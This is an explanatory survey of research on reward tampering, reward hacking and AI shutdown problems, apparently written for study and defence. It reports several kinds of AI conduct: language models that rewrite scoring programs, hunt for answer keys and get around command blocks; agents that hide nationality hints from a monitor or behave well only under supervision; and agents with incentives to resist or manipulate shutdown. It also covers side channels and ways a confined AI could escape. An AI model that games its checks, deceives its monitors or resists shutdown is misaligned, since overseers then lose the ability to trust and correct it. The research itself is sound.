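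*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this environment to test a remedy. A supervisor gives feedback on how desirable an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account. At each step the agent takes one action and independently picks another to ask about. It learns only from the feedback on the action it asked about.

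Suppose the supervisor's approval is 5 for gathering apples and 0 for moving the blocks, but moving the blocks adds 10 to the next approval reading. An agent that learns from feedback on the action it just took receives 10 for moving the blocks and 5 for gathering apples, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, an agent that moves the blocks half the time adds an average of 5 to the feedback on either action. It receives an average of 10 for gathering apples and 5 for moving the blocks, so it learns to gather apples.

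Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
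| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with a secure channel had no reason to move the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is probably about how often agents disturbed them by accident. Decoupled approval matched that rate. In a Q-learning version, decoupling reduced tampering less, from 26% of episodes to 12%.

The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an agent it had not encountered before. But when the researchers trained another agent against the detector, that agent learned to move the blocks in ways the detector missed, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

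The guarantee for decoupled approval assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues accept that many realistic forms of tampering do not work this way. For example, if tampering replaced all feedback with the same number, the agent could learn nothing. The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network trained with access to the true rewards, so the results do not show how well human approval would work.

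### Screening experience with the current objective

Judging changes by the agent's current objective had little practical testing until *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applied the idea to learning agents. When an agent receives a reward that differs from what it expected, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies with the agent's current estimates of reward and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

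One test used a variant of rocks and diamonds in which a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The ordinary learner exploited the change, while the agent using the new method kept prioritizing diamonds. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with 10 runs of each, agents using the method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The agent also needs some early experience without cheating to have a sound basis for judging what comes later. Without this, the method worked no better than ordinary learning. The agent could also reject a legitimate correction that scores badly under its current estimates, so it resembles the agent that preserves its reward function more than the one that accepts correction. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor start can entrench bad preferences.

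A simpler alternative was to freeze the agent's learned model of the reward after early training. This did as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed when the frozen model contained errors.

One gridworld tested input tampering by including a bucket that made every tomato plant look watered. The method resisted the tampering only when the researchers gave it a model that tracked the plants' actual state, much as belief-based rewards require.

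### Shorter planning horizons

*MONA* reports three experiments with a method that trains each action only on immediate reward and an overseer's approval. In one, an agent in a gridworld earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. Agents trained to plan far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. An agent trained with this method pushed in one box, as intended.

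In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with part of its reward depending on those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate tests. Training with MONA produced better programs, though the measured reward was lower.

In a third experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected them using only its summaries. The applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while their cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. It did not learn this with MONA, but the hints returned when the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen model made from the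 summaries. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, not on its outcome.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming experiment, for example, a model could still write a program that hard-coded the expected answers. The method may also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, and its developers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

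### Language models and their scoring programs

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes similar behaviour in commercial models. OpenAI's o3 made one scoring program report perfect results for any answer, which is tampering with the function. In a speed test, it stopped the timer from measuring the real running time, which is tampering with the input. It also copied a correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, which is cheating but doesn't alter the reward channel.

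METR's figures combine all these kinds of cheating. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across a large set of software tasks, and in every run of one AI research task. METR suggests that the model cheated more on the research tasks partly because it could see the whole scoring function. The models received no reward for their scores in these tests, so METR treats the cheating as evidence of what they had learned in training.

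Telling o3 not to cheat barely helped. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), which reproduces METR's results, reports that o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designers probably intended. Each prompt was run only 20 times, so these differences may be due to chance. The model apparently did not misunderstand the task. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" every time.

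Some researchers measure tampering separately. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, detects cheating with hidden tests, AI judges and checks for edited test files. It found explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers deliberately let a model edit its own evaluator during training, and the model replaced the real checks with ones that always passed. They note that developers can usually prevent this more simply by restricting access to the tests.

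Restricting a model's access to the reward channel is harder when the model evaluates itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) warns that models trained on their own judgments of their work may gain control over their rewards. A model could learn writing patterns that raise its scores without improving its answers, and people might struggle to notice them.

Other failures come from badly specified rewards. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model has to produce a 12-digit answer, but the scoring program checks only the last two digits. An answer with ten wrong digits can therefore earn full reward without any tampering. Rogero recounts a related problem at OpenAI, where a reward meant to give models a "nerdy" personality happened to favour mentions of goblins and other creatures, so the models learned to mention them.

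Many of the 2026 cases in Rogero's survey involve finding answers rather than altering scores. The software company Cursor audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking and looked for the answer key, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were also mainly looking for answers. None of these actions requires changing the reward function or its sensors, so removing the incentive to tamper would not necessarily prevent them.

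OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether training makes a model favour its grader over people. They fine-tuned o3 to believe that users, developers and the grading program had certain preferences, then looked at how it behaved when those preferences conflicted. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its training progressed.

Developers could train models with a penalty whenever a monitor catches them cheating. METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses, as happened with REALab's tampering detector. METR suggests using the monitor to find faults in the scoring program and then repairing them. Rogero finds broad agreement that such repairs reduce cheating, but also reports that when one way of cheating is blocked, agents often look for another. When developers of the Qwen models blocked some commands that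 agents had used to find answers, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

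## What the diagrams say about shutdown

Carey made the recommender safer by removing the arrow from users' opinions to the agent's utility. Designers cannot remove a stop button from the diagram in the same way, because the agent would then ignore it. They need the agent to have a response incentive on the button but no instrumental control incentive on the button or the person who presses it.

### A request in the middle of the path

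Carey and Everitt define a shutdown problem as a diagram that contains the path

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ and D₂ are the agent's decisions before and after the human's request, H. H is 0 if she asks for shutdown and 1 if she doesn't. S is 0 if the agent and any other agents it has created shut down, and U is the human's utility. The agent's reward usually depends on S too, so the agent can gain by using D₁ to change what the human requests.

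In the chatbot example, the bot chooses whether to manipulate the user (D₁) and whether to obey (D₂). It has no advance information about whether the user values the conversation. If it neither manipulates nor disobeys, the user's expected utility is 1/2. This would be the average if, for example, half of users gained 1 by continuing and the other half asked to stop and got 0.

A second policy manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It still ends the conversation when the user would be better off without the bot, because the bot can work out what the user wants from the distorted request. But an agent that serves people's wishes without following their instructions can fail them when those wishes change. If the user comes to care only about being obeyed, for example, this policy has an expected utility of −1, while shutting down would give 0.

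### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The agent always shuts down if somebody requests it. The "do" means setting the request directly, so the condition also covers requests that would not normally occur.
- **Vigilance:** if E[U | o] < E[U₀ | o], then H = 0. Here o is what the human observes and U₀ is the utility she would get if the agent shut down. She therefore requests shutdown whenever it would be better for her. The agent has to ensure that she is vigilant with probability 1.
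- **Caution:** E[U₀] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down would not leave the human below a neutral level of utility, set at 0.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. To see why, divide the human's possible observations into two groups. In the first, shutdown would be better for her, so she requests it and the agent obeys. In the second, the agent's actual behaviour is at least as good for her as shutdown. Either way, she does at least as well as if the agent had shut down. Averaging over both groups gives

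E[U] ≥ E[U₀] ≥ 0

where the second step follows from caution. Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable. If it had taken over a hospital's power supply, for example, a vigilant human might leave it running because shutting it down would be worse.

The guarantee still allows some manipulation. An agent could influence a person's mood, preferences or instructions about anything except shutdown, provided it did enough good to compensate. Carey and Everitt's example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. An agent could even manipulate someone into being vigilant.

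Obedience is the easiest of the three conditions to test. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests at different points in recorded tasks, partly because models may have seen fixed test scenarios in their training data. Such tests can find disobedience, but no number of them can establish that the probability of obedience is exactly 1.

Vigilance and caution are harder to build into an agent, because both depend on what actually benefits the human. Carey and Everitt propose maximising reward subject to all three conditions, but acknowledge that this would require knowing the human's utility function. Designers who knew that function could have the agent maximise it directly.

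### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Another approach is to adjust the agent's reward so that it expects the same amount whether or not somebody requests shutdown. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a utility function that would make an agent shut down when its programmers pressed a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. Any agents it created should also obey the button, and it should do its normal job unless the button is pressed.

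A fixed reward for shutting down can easily be too small or too large. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for doing its job, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent can block the button, which reduces its reward by 1, or it can provoke the programmers into pressing it.

| Reward for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Blocks the button | Provokes a press |
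|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 20 |

With a reward of 0, the agent blocks the button. With a reward of 20, it tries to get the button pressed, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately cause harm to persuade its programmers to press it. Only the reward in the middle row gives the agent no reason to interfere.

Penalties for deception or for blocking the button do not solve the problem either. An agent that still gains by deceiving its programmers has a reason to look for a form of deception the penalty does not cover.

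Utility indifference adjusts the compensation so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the request comes. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the method with the example of an AI system whose overseer is ready to destroy it with a detonator. The right compensation removes the reason the system would normally have to take control of the detonator or the overseer.

In Carey and Everitt's version, the agent makes its first decision by maximising E[R | H = 1], where R is the reward for its normal task. It therefore plans as though nobody will request shutdown. This removes its incentive to influence whether anyone requests shutdown, but also its reason to prepare for shutdown. A robot might dismantle a brake that it uses only during shutdown, or create helpers that ignore the off-switch. If a request then came, the robot would try to obey but might be unable to.

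Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, corrects this by making the agent plan for both possibilities. It maximises

E[R | do(H = 1)] + E[R₀ | do(H = 0)]

where R₀ is the reward for shutting down properly. The agent cannot improve its score by making either request more likely, because the formula counts both whatever it does. But it now has a reason to keep the brake and to create only helpers that will stop. This is a path-specific objective, like those of Farquhar and colleagues, with the path from the first decision to the human's request removed.

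Neither form of indifference gives the agent a reason to keep the human informed. Carey and Everitt show this with an example in which manipulating the operator increases the agent's reward for its ordinary task. Both kinds of agent manipulate the operator, who then sometimes fails to request a shutdown that would have been better. This failure is a side effect, since neither agent has an incentive to prevent the request. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

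Safe interruptibility applies a similar idea to agents that learn from repeated interruptions. MIRI's *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016) explains that it concerns interruptions to an agent's everyday behaviour, rather than the changes to an agent's goals that utility indifference addresses. The agent should learn the policy that would be best if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

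In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a box-sorting robot stays indoors because its owner interrupted its trips outside. A safely interruptible version would keep going out. But because it plans as though it will not be interrupted again, it too has no reason to keep its off-switch working.

### Which algorithms learn to avoid interruption

*Safely interruptible agents* proves that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that another common algorithm, Sarsa, needs only a small change. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this to other ways in which a supervisor might replace an agent's action with a different one. They compared four algorithms:

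- Q-learning estimates future reward by assuming that the agent will take its best action next. It therefore ignores the possibility that a supervisor will override that action.
- Virtual Sarsa assumes that the agent will take whatever action its policy chooses next, so it also ignores overrides.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happened, including any override. It learns to avoid situations that lead to interruption.
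- Evolution strategies try whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward. They can learn to avoid interruption and also to make a policy look acceptable to a supervisor.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in Leike and colleagues' off-switch gridworld and in another gridworld where the agent can drink whisky. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random.

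In a third test, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but gets the other task 10% of the time. Doing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor stops the real task and the agent gets −3.

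| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky | What it does under supervision | Average reward under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to cheat in both tasks and gets caught | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | The same | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and cheats there | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves well in the simulation and cheats in reality | 2.7 |

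The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of getting the other task. An agent that chose the real task and always did it properly would average 1.8. Evolution strategies score higher by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring algorithms may be preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

The whisky results show that an agent that ignores overrides, and so does not learn to avoid its off-switch, may also fail to avoid damage to its own controls. Everitt and colleagues trace both behaviours to the same missing arrow, from the override to the agent's action, in the diagram that the algorithm effectively optimises.

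Q-learning ignores an interruption only if the interruption replaces the agent's action. If the training program instead records the agent's original action and treats the interruption as an event in the world, the agent can learn to avoid it. Engineers therefore have to check both which algorithm they use and how their software records an interruption. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent keeps a separate estimate for every action in every situation and tries each action infinitely many times. No agent could do that in a large environment, and interruptions may keep it from trying some actions at all.

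### The off-switch game and its critics

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the off-switch game, letting a rational human decide is never worse for the robot on average, and is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad for her. But the advantage can be very small. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes an assistant, Rob, considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Neth points out that Rob might mishear her answer. With these numbers, mishearing just over 1.2% of answers would make it better not to ask. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly, may also prefer not to learn what the human wants. *The AI off-switch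 problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that if the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even that may not be enough. The robot may also have the wrong model of how people respond. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, the human's expected utility is −2/3 with such a robot, and 2/3 with one that neither manipulates nor disobeys.

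### When the agent knows something the human does not

In the original game, the human has all the relevant information the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a perfectly helpful robot may bypass a perfectly rational human.

In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

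| Computer's operating system | Code written for version 1.0 | Code written for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code. The assistant therefore bypasses the human half the time, because asking would lead her to refuse some code that would have worked.

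The assistant can always defer without losing anything if it can tell the human everything it has observed. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, sometimes makes the best assistant defer less often. These results assume that the human and assistant have exactly the same goal, that they make only one decision, and that there is no penalty for asking. A penalty would give the assistant another reason to act alone.

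### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem concerns an agent that can prevent somebody from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it. Under the theorem's assumptions, the agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, and reliably presses the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. The theorem does not require the agent to share the human's goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the theorem and questions its assumptions.

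The theorem assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. It also assumes that the agent cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself.

Thorstad argues that this may not describe an agent that somebody has explicitly asked to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing could be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may dislike defying them. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something it has found but drops it when told to. This is a fair objection to using the theorem as proof that shutdown will be difficult, but it does not show that training will produce an agent that cares enough about people's wishes. Thornley argues that training a reliable aversion to tampering with the button would be difficult.

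One way around the theorem is Thornley's proposal to give the agent preferences only between possible futures of the same length. The agent could still prefer doing a task well to doing it badly in the time available, but it would have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in this way in 2026, according to Thorstad. The agents collected coins in gridworlds, where pressing a button made the episode longer. The researchers measured neutrality as

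−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that the episode has length l. With two possible lengths, the highest score is 1, which an agent gets by choosing each half the time. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins the agent collected with the most it could have collected in an episode of the same length. The trained agents achieved nearly the best possible scores on both measures.

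Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness misses a loss of performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short episode and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 100. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5, yet receives the maximum usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of "usefulness".

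The neutral agent also delays its shutdown half the time in this example. It has no preference for staying on, but neutrality alone does not make it obey a request to stop. Designers would still have to train it to do that.

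## Whether the diagram matches the machine

The path criterion can rule out an incentive only if every arrow missing from the diagram is also missing from the machine. Designers can remove some arrows by changing what the agent maximises. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter also use physical isolation, which they combine with a causal diagram. Their design extends the one in their *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019).

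### An agent in a sealed room

The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a text reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no outside connection. Its operating system is formally verified, meaning a mathematical proof shows that it meets its specification.

The agent works in episodes with a fixed number of steps. The operator can press a button at any time to open the door, but the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it and the door locks again.

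"Myopic" means that the agent tries to maximise its reward in the current episode only. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode is over and the agent has received all of that reward. The diagram therefore has no path from an action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode. An agent that also tried to maximise reward in later episodes would have a path through the outside world to those later rewards, and might gain by taking control of whoever gives them.

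Cohen and Hutter's team also sketches a room designed to stop information from escaping. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between the layers and a metal cage to block radio waves. The computer is set into the inner concrete wall, out of reach, so the operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, killing the operator. The team considers the operator's risk much smaller than a coal miner's. They also ask whether an operator could send signals by moving around and blocking neutrinos, but these particles pass through almost everything, and a person blocks only about one every few years.

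### What the theorem requires

An agent can misbehave even if the diagram of the room is accurate, because it acts on its own beliefs about where reward comes from. It might believe that its reward is the number the operator enters, or the number stored in the computer's memory. Both beliefs fit all the evidence if nobody has ever altered the memory. But an agent with the second belief might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties of a causal influence diagram do not by themselves show that the agent will behave nicely.

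Their solution is to make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory. At the start of each episode, the agent plans with the model it considers most probable. Other things being equal, a model's initial probability is proportional to βˢ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 and s is the memory the model needs to predict events during an episode. A model that tracks only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks the outside world. If the difference is 10 units, the larger model is initially 1,024 times less probable with a β of 0.5, and 10 billion times less probable with a β of 0.1.

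A model is "benign" if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. The theorem is that, as β approaches 0,

P(from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a benign model) → 1

Designers can therefore bring this probability as close to 1 as they like by choosing a small enough β. The proof makes several assumptions:

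- No information leaves the room during an episode.
- The agent considers a very large set of models, and one of them is true.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Cohen and colleagues offer preliminary evidence for the memory assumption. For each of ten simulated control tasks, they found the smallest neural network that performed better than the median. The network's widest layer had 20 units for a task with 2 state variables, and 1,600 for one with 24. They do not claim that this evidence is conclusive. It compares different tasks, whereas the assumption concerns one environment that contains another.

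The theorem is of limited use for an off-switch because its last assumption is that nobody has tampered with the computer. It therefore cannot show that the computer resists tampering.

This safety would make the agent much less useful. The agent can only exchange text with a person in a locked room, so it could suggest a cancer treatment but not run a factory. Nobody could build it as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. It also needs a human mentor to choose its actions in some episodes, though less and less often. A separate theorem shows that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. But the operator rewards answers that seem right, so the agent has a reason to be convincing even when it is wrong. The safety theorem also doesn't specify how many episodes must pass before the agent plans only with benign models.

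### Proving that an arrow is absent

Proving that an arrow is absent from a real machine requires showing that no action the agent could take would change the protected variable. Nobody can test every possible action, but a mathematical proof can sometimes cover them all.

Computer scientists call the relevant property noninterference. Suppose an AI agent's program and an off-switch program run in separate compartments of one computer. Let a and a′ be any two sequences of actions by the agent's program, and let S(a) be everything the off-switch program can observe when the agent does a. Noninterference requires that

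S(a) = S(a′) for every a and a′

If this holds, the agent's program does not affect anything the off-switch program observes. The proof covers every possible program, so it applies however capable or hostile the agent is.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what memory each program can use and which programs can communicate. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4's code meets its specification. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code.

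In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues added a proof that the kernel allows information to flow only along the arrows of a policy graph. Engineers write this graph to show which compartments may send information to which others. A policy with no route from the agent to the off-switch therefore works like a causal diagram whose missing arrows are backed by a proof.

The proof depends on a model of the machine, and the model leaves out several things:

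- **Timing.** The proof covers what a program can observe in memory, not how long its operations take. Programs on one processor may share its cache, a small store of recently used data, and one program can slow another by filling that store. An agent might learn something from such delays, or cause a delay in the off-switch program.
- **Faulty hardware.** The proof assumes that the processor and memory work as specified. In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that software could change data in memory it had no permission to write to. They found the fault in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.
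- **Devices with direct access to memory.** A network card, for example, may be able to write to memory without going through the kernel. The proof assumes that such access is turned off.
- **Setup.** The proof does not cover the code that starts the kernel, and it cannot tell whether the engineers chose the right policy.

A verified operating system in BoMAI's room would have similar limits, depending on what its proof covered.

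### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, such proofs took too much expert work to be practical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did this work with the company Theorem.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about small test programs that feed data into libraries. Each proof shows that one program will finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they do not cover faults in a physical processor.

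A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, 900 times as many as the original seL4 proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models are suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. A small program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, and the model tries again. Developers therefore don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof, but they still have to make sure it proved the right statement. A library proven never to crash, for example, might still pass messages from an agent to its off-switch.

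The no-crash proofs also establish a simpler property than noninterference, since they consider one run of a program at a time, while noninterference compares every pair of runs. Anthropic's results make it plausible that isolation proofs could take less work, but they don't show how much work one would take for an AI server.

### Circuits that found unexpected paths

A proof about software can also leave out a physical path. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could distinguish two tones. A program generated random circuits using up to 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip, tested them, and repeatedly made altered copies of the best ones.

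To find out which cells the final circuit used, Thompson held cells at a fixed value and checked whether the circuit still worked. Some cells mattered even though no chain of wires connected them to the output. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. A causal diagram drawn from the chip's wiring would have had no arrows for these effects.

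In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a causal path that began outside the circuit. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. Some of the circuits scored well without generating a signal, by picking up radio waves from nearby computers and amplifying them, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial.

The evolutionary process that produced these circuits tried many variations and kept whatever scored well. This was enough to find physical effects that its designers had not considered, even though none of the circuits planned anything. A reinforcement learner also repeats what has earned reward, so it might come across such an effect by accident.

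The comparison is limited because both experiments let the search rearrange electronic hardware directly, while an AI agent can usually change only software. But software also affects a computer's power use, heat and radio emissions. In 2014, researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed that software on a disconnected computer could send data by radio to a phone up to 7 metres away. The path also depended on the phone, which needed its own software to receive the signal.

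### Operators as a path

Operators connect even a well-isolated machine to the outside world. BoMAI's operator, for example, carries information out of the room after every episode. This channel remains open even though the design removes the agent's reason to exploit it.

Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that threatens to cause harm in the outside world unless it gets a high reward. They think an operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing there after leaving, since the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator. This would work only if the operator recognised the danger. An operator could also unknowingly carry out a harmful plan, although the agent would gain no reward from it.

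There is some informal evidence that people can be persuaded to release a confined AI. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in text conversations with two people who were sure they would not release it, but both did. He later played three more games for higher stakes and won one. Yudkowsky kept the conversations private, and a game with a human playing the AI is weak evidence about AI systems.

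For an off-switch, the path runs from the agent's actions to the operator's beliefs, and then to whether the operator presses the button. Carey and Everitt's shutdown diagram includes this path as the arrow from the agent's first decision to the human's request. A proof about a kernel cannot remove that arrow. Maintenance staff provide other paths. At the plant attacked with Triton, they had left the key that protected the safety controllers in the wrong position. An agent could also persuade someone to carry out the kind of physical attack that has defeated attestation.

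### Finding arrows by experiment

Thompson discovered the hidden connections by changing parts of the circuit and observing the output. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers could derive an entire diagram from such experiments, including which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

In one example, a mouse on icy ground runs left or right to look for cheese. The ordinary variables are the direction it chooses, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each also has a mechanism variable, which represents how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position includes how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for its choice is its policy.

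The method has three algorithms:

1. One changes the variables and mechanisms in turn and draws an arrow wherever something else responds.
2. Another uses those arrows to identify decisions and utilities. If the mouse would choose differently on more slippery ice, for example, its choice is a decision.
3. The last works in reverse, from a finished diagram to the responses it predicts. Researchers can use it to check a diagram that somebody drew by hand.

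Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithms are correct under demanding assumptions. Researchers must already have a list of the relevant variables and be able to change each one separately. For an AI agent, they would have to change what its actions lead to and what it gets rewarded for, then give it a chance to adapt. If its weights were fixed, they might have to retrain it for each experiment.

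MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise further objections in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The method has no rule for deciding what counts as a mechanism, so the same system can contain an agent when researchers include mechanism variables and no agent when they leave them out. The method also assumes that some variables in the model represent utilities. MacDermott's team, which includes two of the method's developers, describes it as theoretical rather than practical.

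Experiments are also better at finding arrows than at ruling them out. Suppose only one action in a billion affects an off-switch. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of including that action, but a capable agent might work out which one it is.

### From an incentive to a trained model

Even a diagram that matched the machine perfectly would show only what an optimal agent with a stated utility function would have reason to do. A trained model may not be optimal, and it may be pursuing a different goal.

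Everitt and colleagues' work on reward tampering covers only outer alignment (whether the training objective is a good one), not inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues that objective). They also assume that the agent keeps learning from rewards while it acts. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but they have not worked out the details.

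A deployed language model usually has fixed weights and receives no reward. A diagram with reward as the utility therefore describes what its training encouraged, which may differ from what the model now does. The models in METR's tests altered their scoring programs even though they received no reward for a higher score.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about this gap in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose two utility functions favour the same behaviour in every training situation but very different behaviour in some new one. A training method that could produce any agent that performs perfectly in training could then produce one that pursues the wrong goal in the new situation.

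An agent whose training never includes a shutdown request could learn to finish its tasks unless somebody asks it to stop, or to finish them even if somebody does. Both goals earn the same reward in training. An analyst who checked a diagram of the first goal might find no incentive to interfere with the off-switch, even though the agent had learned the second.

The result shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Real training methods favour some agents over others, and developers can add situations that distinguish the two goals. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent has to collect a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the end and ignored coins placed elsewhere. When researchers varied the coin's position in training, the agent learned to collect it.

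*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for what a trained agent is trying to achieve. Under its definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer prefer its chosen action once another action was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would have no reason to resist if it were certain to stay on anyway.

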